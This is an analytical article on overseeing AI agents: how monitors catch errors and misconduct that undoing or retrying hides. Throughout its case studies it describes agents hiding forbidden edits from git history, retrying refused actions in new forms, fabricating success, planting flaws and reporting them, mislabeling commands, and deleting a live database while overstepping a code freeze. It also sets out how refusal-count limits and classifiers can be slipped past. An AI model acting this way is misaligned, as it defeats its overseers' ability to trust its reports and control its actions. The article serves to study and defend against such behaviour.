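An alarm is useful only if it leads to a correction. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

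An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the loop returned in a different form.

The sample exaggerates how poorly agents respond because it includes only failed runs, leaving out any that an effective response saved. A language model labelled the runs. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of them, and the model placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake in 52. People haven't yet checked a sample of the model's other labels. Still, the runs show that an alarm and a new plan don't prove that an agent has recovered.

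By the same labels, rolling the agent back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake again. An alert should therefore identify the false belief and the evidence against it. The monitor should then check whether later steps still rely on that belief, since the agent may repeat the mistake through a different action.

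## Finding misconduct that undoing or repeating hides

Most agents that undo or repeat something are just trying to complete the task. Occasionally, though, an agent removes the trace of a forbidden action by undoing something, or gets past a refusal by trying again. The table uses variations of the bug fix example to show five such patterns and what a tool that relies on the forward-only assumption would report for each.

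| Pattern | Variation on the bug fix | What the tool reports |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden change, then reversal | The agent edits a protected settings file to get the tests running, then restores it | Ten tests pass, and only the buggy file has changed |
| Refused action in a new form | The software won't let the agent skip a safety check, and the agent finds another way to skip it | One successful call |
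| Best of many attempts | The agent times its fix 20 times and reports only the fastest run | One fast result |
| False statement about repair | The restore fails at step 7, but the agent says it worked | File restored |
| Fabricated success | The agent can't fix the bug and reports ten passing tests anyway | Task complete |

An overseer can't tell from these patterns alone why an agent acted as it did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains the safety checks in the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than the user would approve, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wasn't seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice, and its software blocks a dangerous action whatever the reason. An overseer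 can likewise deal with the effect first and then look for evidence of intent, such as what the agent read before it acted.

### Forbidden changes that the agent reverses

Anthropic documented this pattern in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. During internal use, an earlier version of the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way around the restriction, then made sure its changes wouldn't appear in the project's git history. In a longer account of what seems to be the same case, the model designed its workaround to switch itself off after running. In a code comment, the model gave the harmless reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean.

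Anthropic concedes that the reason is technically plausible, so its researchers also examined the model's internal activity. They used one method that detects patterns linked to particular concepts and another that translates the activity into words. A pattern linked to strategic manipulation was active during the cleanup, and the translation described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic warns that these translations can contain invented details, but the two methods agreed. Together they are better evidence of intent than a tidy history. Most overseers can't examine a model's internal activity, so they would have only the history and the comment.

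Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none from the final version of the model. The real rate may be higher, since the monitoring counted only the cover-ups it recognized. Anthropic believes the model was trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means. The idea that an agent would hide changes this way to serve a secret goal of its own is still conjecture.

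An accident can also turn into a cover-up partway through a run. In another session, the model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model used the answer without disclosing this and adjusted its submission to avoid suspicion. The researchers found no worrying internal patterns when it wrote the search, but patterns linked to cheating appeared once it had seen the answer. An overseer should judge the two steps separately, because the search was probably an honest mistake but the silence afterwards was probably deliberate. Deleting the search results wouldn't have repaired the run, because the model had already seen the answer.

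Agents also delete or undo their own work for innocent reasons. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a coding agent may delete the script it wrote to reproduce a bug. During training, Mythos Preview once began a task that involved harmful content, recognized the problem partway through and reversed its own work. Someone who saw only the final files couldn't tell this from a cover-up. It helps to ask whether the agent had permission to make the original change and whether it told anyone about it.

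To answer these questions, an overseer needs a record of the permissions in force at each step, the state before and after it, and any changes outside the project's own files. The agent must not be able to edit this record. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, examined transcripts from the incident and found small-scale alterations in about 7 percent of them.

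### Refused actions in a new form

A monitor that judges every action separately may refuse one attempt and allow the next without connecting them. Claude Code's auto mode also counts refusals over the whole run. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, before they run. When it refuses one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path instead of a way around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company kept these limits when it made auto mode the default for several subscription plans.

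Claude Almanac, an unofficial copy of the product's documentation, adds that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals but not the total. The limit on total refusals therefore still stops an agent that does permitted work between refusals.

Counting matters because the classifier makes mistakes. On 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, it missed 17 percent. If every new attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is

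1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43 percent

With 20 attempts, the chance would be 98 percent. These figures are probably too high for repeated attempts at the same thing, since the classifier is likely to judge similar actions the same way. Still, a limit of 20 refusals is generous if all the refused actions would achieve the same forbidden result. An overseer who groups refusals by what the action would achieve can set a lower limit for each group.

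The total limit seldom interrupts ordinary work. The classifier wrongly refused 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, and at that rate 20 refusals would take about 5,000 harmless actions. A false refusal usually leads to only one retry, because the agent can continue in another way.

The Mythos Preview system card describes a case with only two refusals, which would have reached neither limit and alerted nobody. A safety classifier stopped an earlier version of the model from writing a script that turned off permission checks. The model acknowledged that the refusal was right, then wrote a version that let the user choose whether to turn them off. The classifier refused this too, and the model wrote a clean script. Patterns linked to evasion were active inside the model during the second attempt, but the translation of its internal activity suggested that it saw leaving the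 choice to the user as legitimate. A reviewer could find the case only if the log kept refused actions, which some order checks discard as failed calls.

Newer models have continued to behave similarly. Anthropic detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of Mythos Preview's responses, mostly when the model lacked the access it needed or a fault blocked it. None of these attempts was subtle, and many failed. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reports rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. The model sometimes overstated what the user had authorized.

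Software often prompts an agent to try again after a refusal, so a new attempt isn't suspicious in itself. In one of Anthropic's examples, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. If the agent had fixed the problem and run the command again, the log would also show a failure followed by a second attempt. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer must judge whether the second action still does what the first one wasn't allowed to do. That requires both actions in full, the reason for the refusal and the user's instructions.

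Sometimes an agent keeps retrying because it is stuck in a loop. During training, Mythos Preview repeated one failed action hundreds of times despite growing evidence that it couldn't succeed. A limit on refusals or failures would stop that run too, so reaching the limit doesn't by itself show that an agent intended to get around a rule.

### Many attempts, one reported result

Reporting only the best of many attempts can make a method look better than it is. Suppose an agent tries 20 equally good methods on a test of 1,000 questions, and each method is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 72.7 percent through luck alone. A tracker that stores only the best progress so far also leaves out the weaker attempts, so it can't expose the problem.

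*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for this bias in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI scientist systems that run experiments and write papers about them. In machine learning, researchers normally develop a method on training data, choose between versions on validation data, and save the test data for one final check. If a system chooses its results by their test scores, those scores are no longer an independent check.

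The researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose ten times per project with the original scores and ten times with the reversed ones.

| System and candidate chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
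|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation | 0% | 49.0% |

When Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate almost half the time. Reversing the scores would have made no difference if the systems had ignored them. This is strong evidence of biased selection but not of deceit, because the developers had given the part of each system that chooses results access to the test scores. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately reported only flattering measures.

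Both systems also sometimes replaced the dataset with a smaller or artificial one, and the finished papers didn't always disclose this. In one run, Agent Laboratory's log recorded a harmless reason for the change, to speed up training or prototyping. The paper was still misleading, since readers would assume the results came from the original data.

To find out whether logs help reviewers, the researchers had a language model audit 200 projects, half of which contained selection bias. The model first saw only each project's paper, and then the paper with the logs and code. They repeated the test for three other flaws, including the use of test data in training.

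| Result | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Biased projects caught | 32% | 67% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 25% | 27% |
| Accuracy over all four flaws | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the extra records, the auditor caught more than twice as many biased projects and raised hardly any more false alarms. It still missed a third of the biased projects, and if only one project in ten were biased, about 22 percent of its flags would be correct. Its flags are therefore better treated as a reason to examine a project than as proof of bias.

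Trying many approaches is normal and often sensible. In the bug fix, the agent makes proper use of the tests when it submits the version that does best on them. Trying many approaches becomes misleading when someone presents the score used to choose a result as an independent check of that result, or conceals the number of attempts. The log should contain every attempt, including those on abandoned branches, with the data each one used and the rule for choosing between them. A reviewer can then test the chosen result on data that none of the attempts used.

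### False statements about repair and undo

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a freeze that should have prevented changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data.

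SaaStr accused the agent of trying to conceal the deletion and falsely claiming that recovery was impossible. Recovery was possible, but the evidence that the agent meant to deceive is much weaker. Lemkin thought that the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known what recovery options it had. The Stack quoted Replit documentation stating that a rollback includes database changes, but the agent may not have read it. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" doesn't settle the question either, because a model can produce a convincing explanation of an action without knowing what caused it.

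Evidence of deception would be stronger if the log showed that the agent had found a working backup before denying that one existed. Lemkin needed a correct answer whether or not the agent was being deceptive, because a user who believes a false denial may give up on recoverable data. An overseer should therefore check the recovery options directly. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would improve the rollback system and separate development databases from live ones. Both measures would help even if the agent had made an honest mistake.

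The same documentation stated that a rollback also restores the AI's conversation context, so recovering the database could remove the agent's false statement from the conversation. An investigator should save a separate copy of the log before rolling back.

Some of Mythos Preview's false statements are harder to explain as ignorance. An earlier version, told to take only read-only actions, tried to post a comment on GitHub and labeled the command a dry run, although it would have posted the comment. When the software blocked the command, the model called the attempt an accident. In other sessions, when users asked earlier versions to look for security flaws, the model occasionally added flaws to the software and reported them as if they had already been there, though only in isolated test environments. Anthropic found clearly dishonest behavior of this sort in fewer than 0.0002 percent of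 responses, and no clear case in the final version.

If an agent plants flaws and then reports finding them, a tool that counts reported flaws would record them as progress. Comparing the reported flaws with the original files would expose the planted ones. A similar problem arises when an agent is rewarded for gains but not penalized for losses, because it can earn reward by repairing damage it caused.

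An agent can also make a false statement by honest mistake. In the terminal-agent study, the agent that built a website in the wrong folder had misread a silent failure as success. If a restore failed silently, an agent might sincerely report that the file was back. The file hashes would show whether the report was true, and the restore command's output would help show whether the agent had good reason to believe it.

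### Success fabricated after recovery fails

Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in about 308 of the 1,184 failed runs in that study (26 percent). They counted runs in which the agent claimed results or completion and supported the claim with fake evidence. The fabrication began at or after the point where the agent lost its chance to recover in 84 percent of cases, and exactly at that point in the median case.

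The researchers conclude that fabrication is a response to failure rather than a cause of it. The timing only partly supports this, because they identified the point of no recovery in hindsight. An agent that invents evidence instead of continuing to repair its work will not recover, so the fabrication may itself determine where that point falls. The finding is more useful for deciding when to check. A claim of success deserves particular care if it comes late in a run, after several repairs have failed.

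In 15 percent of failed runs, fabrication was the agent's main activity after the point of no recovery. Fabrication often occurred alongside other unproductive behavior, such as repeating a failed approach or repairing the wrong problem. So a monitor that has classified a run as a loop should still check the agent's final report.

About a third of the success claims in this study were false, assuming that all 610 successful runs and all 308 runs with fabricated evidence ended with such a claim. Failed runs in which the agent sincerely believed it had succeeded would raise that share. The share should be lower for agents that succeed more often. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its earlier models to falsely claim that it has finished a task.

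Honest mistakes may be common among the failed runs. In 28 percent of them, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome. Such an agent might test the wrong file, see a pass and report success in the mistaken belief that it had succeeded. Earlier errors in a run aren't a reason to suspect a claim of success, since most successful runs had recovered from at least one.

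An agent can also pass a final check by creating what the check looks for. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on deliberately impossible tasks, such as adding a tag to an issue that didn't exist in a project's list of reported problems. The model sometimes created the issue and then tagged it. A tool that looked only for a tagged issue would count this as success. The user could accept or reject the workaround if the model explained it, but would wrongly believe that the issue had already existed if the model reported only that it had added the tag. Comparing the final list with the one from the start of the run would show that the issue was new.

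For the bug fix, a reviewer can rerun the ten tests on the submitted code, outside the agent's control. The reviewer should use the original test files, because Anthropic has seen models delete failing tests instead of fixing the bug. If the tests fail, the log shows which results the agent had seen when it claimed success. If the last result was a time-out, the agent may have misread it, but reporting ten passes after seeing five tests fail is much harder to excuse.
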